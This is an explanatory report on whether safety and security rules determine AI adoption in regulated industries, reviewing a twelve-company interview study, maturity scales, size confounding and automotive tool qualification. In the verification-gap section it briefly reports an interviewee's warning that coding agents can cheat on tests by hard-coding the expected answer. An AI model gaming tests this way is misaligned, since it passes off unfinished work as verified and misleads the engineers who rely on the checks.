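# Does Safety and Security Regulation Determine How Far Firms Adopt AI?

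## The question and what its terms mean

On one view, a firm's investment in fitting artificial intelligence (AI) into its existing systems and its commitment to the effort determine how far it adopts AI. Safety and security rules are barriers on this view, but they do not determine how far adoption goes.

The question comes up most in industries such as car-making and telecommunications. Safety rules are laws and standards meant to prevent physical harm from a product. A carmaker, for example, has to show that its brakes will not fail dangerously, and the standards also cover the software tools its engineers use. Security rules are meant to protect networks and data from attack, leakage or untrusted suppliers, and telecom operators are subject to many of them. If such rules determine how much AI a firm uses, a government that wants more AI in those industries should start with the rules.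 If the firm's own spending determines it instead, loosening the rules would achieve little, and a manager who blames the regulator for a stalled project is probably mistaken.

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at twelve companies for *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) and concluded in May 2026 that "organizational investment outweighs regulatory or size constraints as progression factors". They left that conclusion out of their revised version. Whether it was right depends a good deal on what counts as adoption and what it would mean for a rule to determine it.

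### Adoption and maturity

Surveys count AI adoption as a yes or a no. The survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) asks a business whether it used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the question was about AI "in producing goods or services", but the bureau then changed it to AI "in any business function", which includes drafting emails and other small tasks. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites American results in which 7% of firms answered yes to the narrow question and 17% to the broad one.

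Adoption can mean either an organisation's choice to buy and deploy a tool or an individual's choice to consult it regularly (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025, *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found in American data that either can happen without the other. Rules mainly affect the organisation's choice and have less effect on the individual's. An engineering lead at a retail bank that requires human review of every AI system told Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*) that people there copied AI-generated content into their work without recording its source.

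Adoption maturity is a separate measure of how deeply a firm uses AI in its processes, given as a level on a scale. A firm where three people summarise documents with a chatbot and a firm whose code goes through AI review every night both answer yes to the census question. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure the difference among the large American companies in that index. They had a language model grade the AI passages in each company's annual filing on a five-step scale, and checked the grades by hand. The bottom step means no evidence of current use, and the top step means AI is at the core of the firm's strategy and finances. In 2025, 82% of the companies were above the bottom step, 21% were on the top two steps and 11% were on the top step. Any of these figures could be called "the adoption rate", depending on the lowest step that counts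 as adoption.

Rules could easily affect the maturity of a firm's AI use without affecting whether the firm uses AI at all. For example, a carmaker can buy an AI assistant for every engineer and still be unable to let AI write braking software. Every company in the twelve-company study had AI in production use, meaning as part of a live workflow and not only in trials. Because the companies did not differ in whether they used AI, the study can only provide evidence about how regulation relates to maturity.

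Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues counted a company as "regulated" when external rules constrained its development process or its tools. This working definition is sensible but coarse, because it groups a firm that needs documented evidence for each of its safety tools with a firm that only has to keep its source code in the country. It is also not obvious which firms count as unregulated. Jan Bosch, a software professor who co-wrote the study, refers in *The AI-driven company* (2025), a series of columns, to firms subject to regulatory compliance, "and which company isn't these days".

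### The six levels and their critics

The study's maturity scale covers only software development. In *Towards AI-Driven Organizations* (2026), Bosch and Olsson derived five levels from earlier interviews, and the twelve-company study added a level 0 for staff who use AI on their own. Much of the scale depends on the use of agents. These are AI systems that plan and carry out a task in several steps, using other software as they go, whereas assistants mostly answer requests.

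| Level | Name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual use | Staff use AI tools that the company has not provided | An engineer puts a question to a private chatbot account |
| 1 | AI assistants | The company provides assistants, sometimes with light use of agents | Code completion, help with debugging and documentation |
| 2 | Task agents | An agent has charge of one bounded task | Review of proposed code changes, analysis of fault logs |
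| 3 | Collaborative AI | A person directs several agents that delegate subtasks across stages of development | One architect supervises agents that write requirements, code and tests |
| 4 | System builders | Agents produce complete software from a statement of intent | A team describes a system and receives it tested and documented |
| 5 | Self-optimising AI | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software on their own | Software in use tries out alternatives and rewrites parts of itself |

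The examples for levels 3 to 5 follow Bosch, whose column on the engineering ladder describes an enterprise architect working with a set of agents in this way. The 2026 study rated each company by its most advanced production use and recorded experiments separately, so a company with a multi-agent prototype but only assistants in daily work was at level 1.

One objection is that a company can be on several levels at once. In their work with Kazman and others, Bosch and Olsson, two of the study's three authors, describe the single ladder, including their own earlier version, as "concealing more than it reveals". An automotive software architect in that work reported that AI had little authority over system architecture, rather more over building components, and a growing amount over restructuring code inside modules. It is hard to place that company on one level. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*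 (2026) makes the same point about organisations in general, which can be at several stages of integration because different tasks move at different speeds. Castellacci goes further and argues that a firm-level score averages over unlike applications, so researchers should count applications and build any score for the firm from those.

The twelve-company study rated each firm by its most advanced team rather than by an average, which tends to raise the scores of large firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any software team has a 5% chance of running a task agent. A firm with two teams then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such team, while a firm with fifty teams has a 92% chance, although its teams are no more advanced. If regulated firms are mostly large, they will look mature on such a scale partly because they have more teams. The interviews may have had the opposite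 effect, since four of the large companies had a single interviewee, and one person sees only part of a big firm.

Critics also object to treating a higher level as better. Bosch and colleagues argue that the authority a firm gives to AI should match its means of checking the results. Too much authority creates risk, while elaborate checks on limited use of AI create needless friction. They compare an automotive team that aims at fewer than one failure in 100 million hours with a vendor of crew-planning software for airlines. The two scored similarly on most of the study's technical dimensions, but the planners can monitor the results and recover from a bad one, while the automotive team mostly cannot. A carmaker at level 2 may therefore be where it ought to be, and describing it as held back assumes that it should be higher.

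The choice of scale can also affect the answer. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) compares five rival models. One ranks by how much autonomy the AI has, another by how the developer's role changes, and another by a mix of autonomy, controls and governance. The paper's own model ranks by the feedback loops in the code and its surrounding infrastructure. A heavily regulated firm might well score low on autonomy and high on controls, so regulation would appear to reduce adoption on one scale and increase it on the other.

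*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026) defends maturity scales on the grounds that firms adopting AI need both an assessment and a direction, and that a scale can cover technology, organisation and people together. This report needs some such scale, because a yes-or-no measure would miss the effect of a rule that lets firms adopt AI but limits how far they use it. In the 2026 study, however, a company's level describes only its most advanced area, as far as the interviewees could tell.

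### Office, workshop and product

Firms use AI in at least three places, and the rules do not apply equally to all of them. The first is office work, such as drafting messages, ranking job applications and classifying transactions. The second is the tools engineers use to design and test things. The third is the product or network itself, as when a car uses AI to recognise what is on the road.

Bosch describes one ladder of AI adoption for business processes and another for products. The first starts with what he calls playtime, when individuals try AI out for their own productivity, and ends with a company that has redesigned every activity around AI. The second starts with a model that the firm trains once and embeds in the product, passes through features such as adaptive cruise control, and ends with products that make no sense without AI, such as autonomous vehicles. A firm can be at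 different levels on the two ladders. A carmaker could sell a vehicle near the top of the product ladder while its engineers use no AI beyond a code assistant to write the software.

A car-safety standard covers the car and, through tool qualification, many engineering tools. Tool qualification is documented evidence that engineers can trust a software tool for safety-related work. The standard does not affect how the marketing department writes its emails. Security rules cover different parts of the firm, because a rule about where data may go applies to whoever holds the data. Export-control law required one defence supplier in Bosch and colleagues' interviews to keep its AI infrastructure inside its home country, which narrowed its choice of models from the start.

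The evidence on regulated firms also comes from different parts of the firm. Surveys cover a lot of office work. Bonney and colleagues found that sales and marketing was the most common function for AI among American firms that use it, at 52%. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues looked only at engineering. Yu and colleagues' scale combines all kinds of AI use, and Meta's top score rests on a passage that mentions both the systems that rank content in its apps and the tools that make its developers more efficient. So a survey that finds regulated firms adopting AI as readily as others and interviews that find regulated engineers limited to assistants can both be right. A development lead at the crew-planning vendor evidently saw this difficulty, as he began his interview by asking which kind of AI use the questions were about.

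### Four meanings of "determine"

In its strongest sense, the claim that regulation determines adoption means that the rules alone fix how far a firm adopts AI, so anyone who knew a firm's rules could tell its level of adoption. Two firms under identical rules with different levels of adoption are enough to refute this. When an author offers a couple of advanced regulated firms as proof that regulation does not determine adoption, the examples refute only this strong claim, which hardly anyone would defend.

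A more serious claim is that rules explain most of the difference between firms in how far they adopt AI. This is a statistical claim, and whether it is true depends on which firms are in the sample. Among European carmakers, rules explain almost none of the difference, because all of them work under much the same standards. If a few hundred web start-ups are added to the sample, the same rules may explain a lot, and both results would be correct. "Investment outweighs regulation" therefore has no settled meaning until someone names the population, and twelve companies recruited through professional networks are not an obvious choice of population.

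Rules could also set a ceiling on maturity that a firm cannot currently raise by spending more. Below the ceiling, investment might account for every difference between firms, so a researcher who compared averages would see no sign of regulation. The effect would show only among firms at the ceiling that had the money and the will to go further. Bosch and colleagues report a fairly clear case from defence surveillance, where national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions. The practitioner they interviewed was explicit that the law was the obstacle, whatever the technology could do. He also expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict, so ceilings can move, though firms do not move them themselves.

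A barrier, by contrast, raises the cost of adoption or delays it, but firms can overcome it with money and effort. The wording of a rule does not always show whether it is a barrier or a ceiling. A standard that requires tool qualification is a barrier if a firm can produce the evidence at some price. If nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for a system that may give different answers to the same question, the requirement is a ceiling until somebody works out how.

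The last possibility is that rules decide the outcome only for firms where the project was already a close decision. This is the least dramatic reading and seems to be overlooked. It is also the easiest to show with numbers.

All of these readings assume that rules hold AI back, but a firm might adopt AI sooner because of its rules. Regulated engineering depends on traceability, a documented chain from each requirement to the code and the tests that satisfy it. Participants in the twelve-company study pointed out that no individual can keep in mind the full regulatory traceability of a complex product, or a backlog of 100,000 tickets. AI could plausibly do this kind of work, and the rules create more of it. Bosch's engineering ladder already includes an agent that helps teams without compliance experience work out which steps and documents the regulations require.

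### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm saves $5,000 a year for each engineer who works with AI. Whatever its size, it pays $0.6m a year for the infrastructure (data access, platforms, toolchains and tests) that connects AI to its existing systems. Safety and security rules cost it another $1m a year in documentation and tool qualification. They also cut the saving to $3,500 per engineer, because people have to check more of the output by hand.

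| Engineers | Net gain without the rules | Net gain with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | +$0.4m | −$0.9m |
| 400 | +$1.4m | −$0.2m |
| 5,000 | +$24.4m | +$15.9m |

With 200 engineers, the firm adopts AI without the rules but not with them, so the rules determine its decision. With 5,000 engineers, the rules are only a barrier, because they cost the firm $8.5m a year but don't change its decision.

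Without the rules, AI pays for itself once a firm has more than 120 engineers ($0.6m divided by $5,000). With them, the break-even point rises to about 457 engineers ($1.6m divided by $3,500). Firms with fewer than 120 engineers would not adopt AI either way, and firms with more than 457 would adopt it either way. The rules prevent adoption only among firms between those sizes.

The firm with 400 engineers is in that band, and it is a difficult case for anyone who wants to treat regulation and investment as competing explanations. Adopting AI under the rules would lose it $0.2m a year, so it stays out. It would adopt if the rules were removed. It would also adopt under the same rules if it halved its integration costs to $0.3m, because it would then gain $0.1m a year. The rules and the integration costs both kept it out, so there is no answer to which of them really determined the outcome.

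The same rule can determine adoption for some firms and only add a barrier for others. A researcher's findings will therefore depend on which firms they study and how they count them. Researchers who interview large companies will mostly hear about the barrier. A count of all firms, most of them small, will include more cases in which the rule decided whether the firm adopted AI, while weighting the count by employees will give large firms more influence on the result.

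Two changes to the example show the other possibilities. First, a rule that forbids the use outright is a ceiling. The gain is then zero at every size, and the firm with 5,000 engineers forgoes $24.4m a year however much it spends. Second, if the rules require a lot of compliance paperwork, AI might save $2,000 per engineer on that work on top of the $3,500. The regulated firm with 5,000 engineers would then gain $25.9m, more than an unregulated firm of the same size, so it would have the stronger reason to adopt. A firm with 200 engineers would still lose $0.5m, so the same rule would push large firms towards AI and keep small ones out.

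Unlike in the arithmetic, real managers do not know the saving in advance, which matters for the rival explanation. Among the technology companies in the S&P 500, Yu and colleagues found an average profit margin of 14.4% where AI was absent, 12.4% where it had reached specific products or processes, and 17.4% where it was deeply embedded. These are only associations, but if margins do fall before they rise, a firm needs to be able to persist through the period of lower margins. Organisational commitment, meaning sustained funding, leadership backing, training and changes to workflows, is partly a willingness to keep paying before the savings exceed the costs.

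### Size, and where commitment comes from

Integration and compliance costs are largely fixed, which favors adoption by larger firms. Survey data from the U.S. Census Bureau are consistent with this, showing that 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on account records for the business version of ChatGPT, shows that adoption among listed American companies also skews towards larger companies and those that spend more on research.

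Firm size is also related to regulation. Carmakers and telecoms companies tend to be large, and in the twelve-company study six of the seven regulated companies were large, against one of the other five. Size is therefore a confounder, a third factor that is related to both regulation and adoption and distorts any plain comparison between them. The distortion can reverse the result. In an invented example with the study's proportions, 40% of large unregulated firms and 15% of small ones use AI in a certain way, and regulation lowers each rate by ten points, to 30% and 5%. Regulation reduces adoption at every size, yet about 26% of all regulated firms use AI this way, against 20% of unregulated firms, because nearly all the regulated firms are large. An observer who compared the two groups without accounting for size would conclude that regulation does not reduce adoption, or even increases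 it.

The usual remedy is to compare firms of similar size, which works in principle. Doing so may matter less for maturity than for adoption. Yu and colleagues found little relation between headcount and the depth of AI use outside the technology sector. But every company in that index is big, so the result doesn't show what happens between 50 and 5,000 employees, where a fixed cost has most of its effect.

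Adjusting for size corrects an error, but commitment is harder to deal with, since it may itself be a product of regulation. Bosch and colleagues observed that software-services firms with no external regulator have to invent their own governance of AI, while regulated industries get theirs from outside. A firm that has safety managers, documented processes and a budget for evidence because rules required them already has some of what a serious AI programme needs. If such firms then do well with AI, an analyst who compares firms with equal commitment will credit commitment and wrongly conclude that regulation makes no difference, because the comparison has removed the route by which the rules had their effect.

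This kind of influence need not favour AI. The bank with the compulsory human review had strong governance but made only limited, assistive use of AI, and its engineering lead described the slowdown as a trade-off the bank had chosen to reduce risk. That choice is also a form of commitment, but it keeps maturity low.

The two explanations also overlap in firms' accounts. Bosch advises firms to build compliance into their development pipelines from the start to speed up innovation, and warns that their products will have no viable market without safety, traceability and regulatory alignment. A carmaker that follows this advice might pay for automated tests that record which requirement each piece of code satisfies. It needs these tests both to meet the safety standard and to let an agent change the code. One person might record the spending as a cost of regulation, and another as an investment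 in integration.

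## The twelve-company study behind the claim

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that investment outweighs regulation. Their evidence was only practitioners' descriptions of the AI tools their engineers used and the trouble they had with them. The study had no figures for the cost of compliance or for investment in integration, and a researcher needs both to separate the two.

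### How the interviews worked

The authors recruited participants through professional networks, seeking people whose jobs let them see which AI tools their company had adopted and how it made such decisions. Three companies had fewer than 100 employees, two had between 100 and 1,000, and seven had more than 1,000. Member companies of Software Center, a research partnership between universities and industry, partly funded the study.

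The interviews averaged more than 45 minutes. Participants described their role and their company's use of AI, and the interviewer placed the company on the six-level scale. The next questions depended on that level, so participants at companies with code assistants and those at companies with task agents answered partly different ones. This gave the authors more detail, but they acknowledge that it made companies at different levels harder to compare. If only Level 2 participants mentioned a problem, for example, it may be because nobody asked the others about it.

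The authors then summarised each transcript under the same headings, compared the summaries and regrouped the reported limitations until the categories stopped changing. They used two locally run language models to look for anything the summaries had missed, checked every suggestion against the transcripts and accepted 11. This is careful work for a small exploratory study, but it relies on what participants reported, since nobody watched the tools in use.

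Recruitment is a bigger problem for the question about regulation. Participants had to have a view of AI tools already integrated at their company, so a company that had not adopted any could hardly have qualified. In the invented example above, the firm with 400 engineers that the rules kept out would have had nobody to interview. The twelve companies therefore cannot show how many firms the rules kept from adopting AI at all.

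### What the companies reported

Seven of the twelve companies were at Level 1. Their engineers used assistants to generate, debug, document and explain code. Some also used agents inside their coding tools, but only ad hoc, and they had to explain the context and the aim each time. Two participants said that for complex or niche tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check generated code line by line and debug it. Participants also feared no longer understanding the codebase, because AI produced code faster than people could review it.

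Four companies were at Level 2. Their agents wrote documentation, reviewed code, analysed proposed changes and searched logs for faults. People could audit the output of each task, which had to pass a reviewer, a test or some other guardrail before the next step. No participant described an agent that completed a whole stage of development by itself.

The remaining company was at Level 3. It ran multi-agent pipelines in cloud software that it deployed for clients. The agents delegated tasks to one another and re-ranked search results. Errors could still spread from step to step in a long interaction, and people still had to judge whether the output was right in substance.

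### Regulated and unregulated companies

The count below is based on the company descriptions in the paper's first version. The rows for size are calculated from the fact that six of the seven regulated companies were large and two of the seven large companies had reached Level 2. "Smaller" means up to 1,000 employees.

| Group | Companies | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulated, all** | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
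| Regulated, large | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Regulated, smaller | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Not regulated, all** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Not regulated, large | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not regulated, smaller | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the seven regulated companies (43%) and two of the other five (40%) were at Level 2 or above, so at first sight regulation made no difference.

The odds ratio is a standard measure of the difference between the two groups. Four regulated companies were at Level 1 and three were at a higher level, so their odds of being higher were 0.75. Three of the other companies were at Level 1 and two were higher, so their odds were 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.1, where 1 would mean no difference. But with so few companies, the 95% confidence interval, a rough range of the values that the data do not rule out, runs from 0.1 to 12. If 40% of all unregulated firms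 were at Level 2 or above, that interval would allow the share among regulated firms to be anything from 7% to 89%. The table is therefore compatible both with rules that nearly shut firms out of agents and with rules that strongly encourage their use.

Twelve companies are also too few to detect even a very large effect reliably. Suppose that rules cut the share of firms at Level 2 or above from 60% to 20%. A study of seven regulated and five unregulated companies would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. To detect a more ordinary drop, from 40% to 30%, four times out of five, a researcher would need about 350 companies in each group. These calculations are generous because they assume the companies were chosen at random.

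The absence of regulated companies at Level 3 is equally hard to interpret. A ceiling at Level 2 would produce it, but so could chance. If regulated companies reached Level 3 at the same one-in-five rate as the unregulated companies in the sample, a group of seven would still include none at Level 3 about 21% of the time.

The result also depends on how the authors classified individual companies. One of the two unregulated companies above Level 1 works in financial technology, where many laws cover payments and personal data, but the authors did not count it as regulated. If they had, four of the eight regulated companies would be at Level 2 or above, compared with one of the four others, and the odds ratio would rise from 1.1 to 3. Their definition may justify leaving it out, since a payment law can apply to a company's product without dictating how its engineers write code. But such companies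 are hard to classify. Bosch and colleagues put a retail bank in the regulated group but grouped a practitioner from a payments firm with the enterprise software companies, even though they described the firm's systems as bound by regulation.

An error in the other direction would matter just as much, and it is easy to make from a single interview. If one of the regulated companies at Level 2 really belonged at Level 1, the odds ratio would fall to 0.6. Moving one company can therefore change the finding from rules making no difference to rules helping or hurting adoption.

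### Large and small companies

The authors claimed that investment matters more than either regulation or company size. Two of the seven large companies were at Level 2 or above, compared with three of the five smaller ones. Both the survey data and the study's method of rating companies would lead one to expect the opposite.

Chance could easily explain it. Assigning the five higher places at random would give two or fewer to large companies about 31% of the time. Recruitment could also explain it. The large companies in a software researcher's network may be fairly typical of their industries, but a 60-person company that comes to the attention of AI researchers is probably keener on AI than most companies its size. In that case, the smaller companies in the sample are weak evidence about small companies in general.

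The bigger difficulty is that size and regulation almost coincide. Only two companies break the pattern, one large and unregulated and the other smaller and regulated. Among the large companies, two of the six regulated ones were at Level 2, while the unregulated one was at Level 1. Among the smaller companies, the regulated one was at Level 2, while two of the four unregulated ones were at Level 2 or 3. At both sizes, a larger share of regulated companies was at Level 2 or above. A reader could truthfully cite this to argue that rules promote AI, but the comparison at each size depends on one of those two companies.

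### Investment and the Level 3 company

The authors credited organisational investment with the progress companies had made, but they did not measure it. They asked about participants' context, the company's practices, its problems and workarounds, and what participants hoped agents would do. They did not collect data on budgets, training hours or the number of people working on integration, so the table has no column for investment and the study cannot compare all three factors.

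Interviews can reveal causes that a table cannot. An engineer who spent a year connecting an agent to a company's document stores knows that the project would have failed without that work. Several such accounts would be decent evidence that investment matters, but they would not show that it matters more than regulation. Showing that would require comparing companies that invested similar amounts under different rules, or different amounts under the same rules. The argument could also be circular. If a company is judged to have invested because it now runs agents in production, then investment will explain maturity in every case, whatever really happened.

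The single Level 3 company went furthest, so the explanation ought to be easiest to see there. In the first version, the authors attributed its success partly to its freedom from formal qualification requirements. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that regulation was a minor factor.

The company also had the advantages of one consolidated cloud platform and little old code to maintain, which fits the view that integration infrastructure matters most. With only one such company, nobody can tell whether the platform, the lack of old code or the lack of qualification requirements made the difference, or whether it needed all three. It is also unclear whether the platform reflects investment. A company with up to 1,000 employees and little old code may never have accumulated the fragmented systems that a large manufacturer would have to pay to consolidate.

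### Four barriers

The more informative part of the study is its account of what went wrong. Four barriers recurred across the companies.

Context management was the difficulty of giving an AI system the information it needs. This is hard because a model can take in only so much text at once, and because large companies keep their code, requirements, architecture documents and regulations in separate places that different people maintain. One participant's company used agents to find scattered product knowledge but avoided having AI write its embedded code (the software built into devices). The participant called it "an unfair comparison between the developer and the agents" because only the developer has all the information.

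The second barrier was poor performance on proprietary content. Models are trained mostly on public text, which includes little about a company's internal programming languages, packages, definitions and hardware tools. Companies can adapt a model to this material, but the one that tried found it costly and of limited use.

The third barrier is non-determinism. Models tend to vary their answers, which makes AI tools hard to qualify. Tests and static analysis (software that inspects code without running it) catch some kinds of error but do not establish that the code does what its author meant.

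Data confidentiality kept some companies from sending their code to an outside provider. These companies often had to run smaller models themselves, which participants considered less capable than the large cloud models.

Regulation contributes to some of these barriers much more than others. It makes non-determinism a problem most directly, through tool qualification. Security rules can impose confidentiality, although a company with trade secrets would want some of it anyway. Fragmented documents and in-house programming languages would trouble an old manufacturer even without a regulator, though regulations add to the documents. Contrasting regulation with the practical difficulties of integration is therefore misleading, because some of those difficulties result from regulation.

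The authors listed context management and non-determinism at every level, but they did not list confidentiality or proprietary content for the Level 3 company. That company apparently did not face the barrier that security rules most often create. The omission may mean little, though, because the interviewers asked different questions at different levels.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues say that the barriers are not new. They cite an earlier study, *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026), for its findings on determinism, traceability and regulatory compliance. Sun and Staron held focus groups with ten senior experts from four companies that write embedded software, and listed fourteen challenges.

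### The verification gap

The authors also explain how the barriers combine. Four of the twelve companies, two at Level 1 and two at Level 2, had built something more advanced than anything they used in production. The authors call the difference between what a company can get AI to do and what it can put into its workflow the "capability–deployment verification gap", and they trace it to two causes.

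One is information asymmetry. The agent lacks some of the knowledge it needs to produce appropriate output, because that knowledge is scattered, there is too much of it, or the model does not understand the company's own material. The other is what they call qualification absence. Even when the agent has all the information, somebody has to establish that the output is acceptable, and for many tasks companies trust only a human reading it. No automated method yet does this on a large scale.

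A hypothetical case shows why the two causes have to be fixed together. An agent changes the code that controls a pump so that the pump restarts after a fault. The code compiles and passes its tests, but a safety document that the agent was not given requires the pump to stay off until a technician has inspected it. An automated checker without the document will approve the change. Giving the document to both would help, but the company would still need a way to confirm that the agent had followed it, and there may be no test for that.

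Interviews at other companies support this. The development lead at the crew-planning vendor told Bosch and colleagues about an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, where output that is usually right is still hard to trust if nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Another interviewee, at an enterprise services firm, warned that agents can cheat on a test by writing the expected answer into the code, so a company has to check for that as well.

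In *Assistance to Autonomy*, a review of the research literature, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson (2026) similarly concluded that agents spread mainly where their output is verifiable. From about 1,600 publications, they kept 92 that reported a working agent system for software development. Work was most mature in testing, maintenance, deployment and coding, where a computer can check the result by running it. Requirements and design, where checking takes judgement, had almost nothing beyond academic prototypes.

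Only 13 of the 92 systems came from an industrial setting, and the review covered only peer-reviewed publications. Companies that use agents seldom write academic papers about them, so the review probably understates industrial use. The review also comes from the same three people as the interview study, so its agreement with that study is weaker support than an independent team's would be.

Still, if verifiability is what limits agents, adoption depends partly on the kind of task. An unregulated company that wants an agent to decide what a product should do has the same trouble checking the result as a carmaker does. The Level 3 company had no formal qualification requirements but still needed people to evaluate what its agents produced, so rules did not create the verification gap.

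Rules can determine how a company may deal with mistakes in AI output. An unregulated company can have an engineer look over the output, accept an occasional mistake and fix it later. One of the safety-regulated companies required two evaluators for code review. A regulated company at Level 2 had built an experimental system of several agents for assessing risks, but could not use it for safety-related work because it could not supply the required documented limits on the system's behaviour. For now, that requirement limits how far the company can adopt AI.

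In the table, the company counts as one of three regulated firms that reached Level 2, and therefore as evidence that regulation did not hold firms back. But the interviews with the company contain the study's clearest example of a rule holding a firm back, which the table cannot show.

### The revised version

The authors revised the paper later in 2026. They moved the table of levels by regulatory status from the main text to a supplement and dropped the claim that investment outweighs regulation and size. They gave no reason in the paper. The new version attributes the Level 3 company's level to its consolidated platform and light burden of old code, and omits the earlier remark about qualification requirements. That is a pity, because the remark was one of the few places where the first version connected a company's level to the rules it worked under.

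The revised version is more cautious in other respects too. The authors present their results as reported practices in the companies they studied, and warn that one person's account may miss what happens elsewhere in a large organisation. They also note that recruitment favoured people already aware of AI, which limits what the results show about smaller or less active firms. The claim about investment would have been hard to keep alongside these warnings.

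Withdrawing the claim does not make its opposite true, but the interviews still support some conclusions, mainly those that need only one example. Three regulated companies had task agents in production use, so their rules did not rule out Level 2, and regulated engineering is not confined to code assistants. The interviews are also good evidence that human review is both the safeguard companies trust and what slows them down, since participants from regulated and unregulated companies described it in much the same way.

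The twelve cases do not refute even the strongest claim about regulation. The seven regulated companies were at two different levels, but this could be because those at Level 1 faced stricter rules than those at Level 2.

In September 2026, Bosch and Olsson, two of the three authors, and their colleagues reported a contrast between regulated and unregulated firms, after sorting the organisations of their 18 interviewees by domain. In the safety-critical and regulated group, law or industry policy required human oversight, and organisations deliberately limited how much agents could do. In the enterprise software firms, agents had a lot of authority in development work, and the main worries were the burden of checking their output and the loss of skills among junior engineers. This is what one would expect if rules held maturity down. But the two groups also differ in how much harm a failure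 can do, and a company that makes underwater vehicles would presumably be careful with agents even without regulation.

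## How safety rules affect AI use in car-making

A carmaker would test its brake software carefully even if no standard required it, so safety rules affect its use of AI only through what they demand beyond that. For the tools that engineers use, most of the extra demand comes from one clause of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The clause, in Part 8, covers confidence in the use of software tools. Its current text is ISO (2018). In 2024 the standards body marked it for revision, and a new draft is under way. ISO 26262 is not a law, but carmakers write it into contracts with suppliers, and a firm that had ignored it would be in a weak position in court after an accident.

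### How tool qualification works

A compiler, which translates an engineer's code into instructions for the chip, can put an error into the software, and a code checker can miss an error already there. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, explains how ISO 26262 deals with both problems. Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and chief technology officer of a company that sells code checkers.

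The firm starts by recording the tool's version and settings, its task, its operating environment, and the strictest safety level of the software it will affect. These automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D for functions whose failure is most dangerous, such as braking. The firm then decides whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one. If it could, the firm estimates how likely the rest of its process is to prevent or catch that error. These two judgments determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

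| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Chance of preventing or catching the error | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Needed |

The level expresses how much confidence the firm needs in the tool, so TCL3 requires the most work. According to a Siemens guide, the level depends on how a firm uses the tool as well as on the tool itself, and tools built in-house need a level too. An AI agent built by a carmaker's own engineers would therefore need one.

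The standard gives a firm four ways to qualify a tool. The firm can rely on evidence from earlier use, assess how the vendor developed the tool, validate the tool by testing, or choose a tool that the vendor developed to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard most strongly recommends the last two. To validate a tool, the firm tests it against its functional specification, in the firm's own environment and with the exact settings used in production. An independent party then reviews the documents.

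Bagnara says a code checker needs thousands of tests and a compiler needs tens of thousands. Vendors sell kits of ready-made tests, which Bagnara estimates can cut the effort by a factor of ten to a hundred. The firm that uses the tool is still responsible, and Bagnara calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax.

Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, part of the manual for its commercial testing tool Reactis, gives a full set of tool confidence level (TCL) ratings. One use of Reactis is to check whether finished code behaves like its design model. If Reactis reports a difference that does not exist, an engineer will investigate and discover the mistake, so the vendor rates this error at TCL1. If Reactis misses a real difference, nothing else may reveal it, so the vendor rates that error at TCL3. Most uses of Reactis could produce at least one error of the second kind, so the tool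 generally needs the highest level of confidence.

### A language model that drafts brake code

Suppose a carmaker has a language model draft the function that releases brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock. This is ASIL D software, and the model can introduce an error into it. The carmaker cannot eliminate that possibility, but it can improve its chance of catching the error.

With full independent testing, engineers who have not seen the draft write tests from the requirements. A static analyser inspects the code, and the tests run on the real control unit while a computer simulates the rest of the car. If the carmaker can show that this process would almost certainly expose a faulty draft, the model is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. The carmaker may know almost nothing about how the model works, because it relies on the analyser and the test equipment instead. It has to qualify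 those tools because they can miss errors, but they are conventional tools with specifications and, often, ready-made qualification kits.

It is hard to show that the tests would almost certainly expose an error, even for ordinary tools. Bagnara gives the example of tests that cover all the decision logic in an engineer's source code. After the compiler rearranges that code to make it faster, the same tests may cover only 50% to 80% of the logic in the compiled version. A carmaker using an AI model would also have to argue that tests it designed to catch human mistakes will catch the model's mistakes.

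If the only check is an engineer who reads and approves the draft, some of the language model's errors can get through, and hardly anyone has good figures on how often reviewers miss them. The chance of detection should therefore be rated medium at best, and quite possibly "low or unknown". That puts the model at TCL2 or TCL3, so the carmaker has to qualify it.

All four methods are hard to apply to language models. Evidence from earlier use is thin when the vendor replaces the model every few months. The carmaker can seldom examine the vendor's development process in any depth, and vendors of general-purpose models did not develop them to a car-safety standard. Validation is also difficult, because a tester can check a compiler against the definition of the C language but has no comparable specification of what a language model should write for every possible request.

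The carmaker could instead test the model on a sample of drafting tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the model gets fewer than one function in 1,000 wrong, the carmaker would need it to complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without an error. Somebody would have to check all 3,000 answers independently, so the carmaker would still need the independent testing it was trying to avoid.

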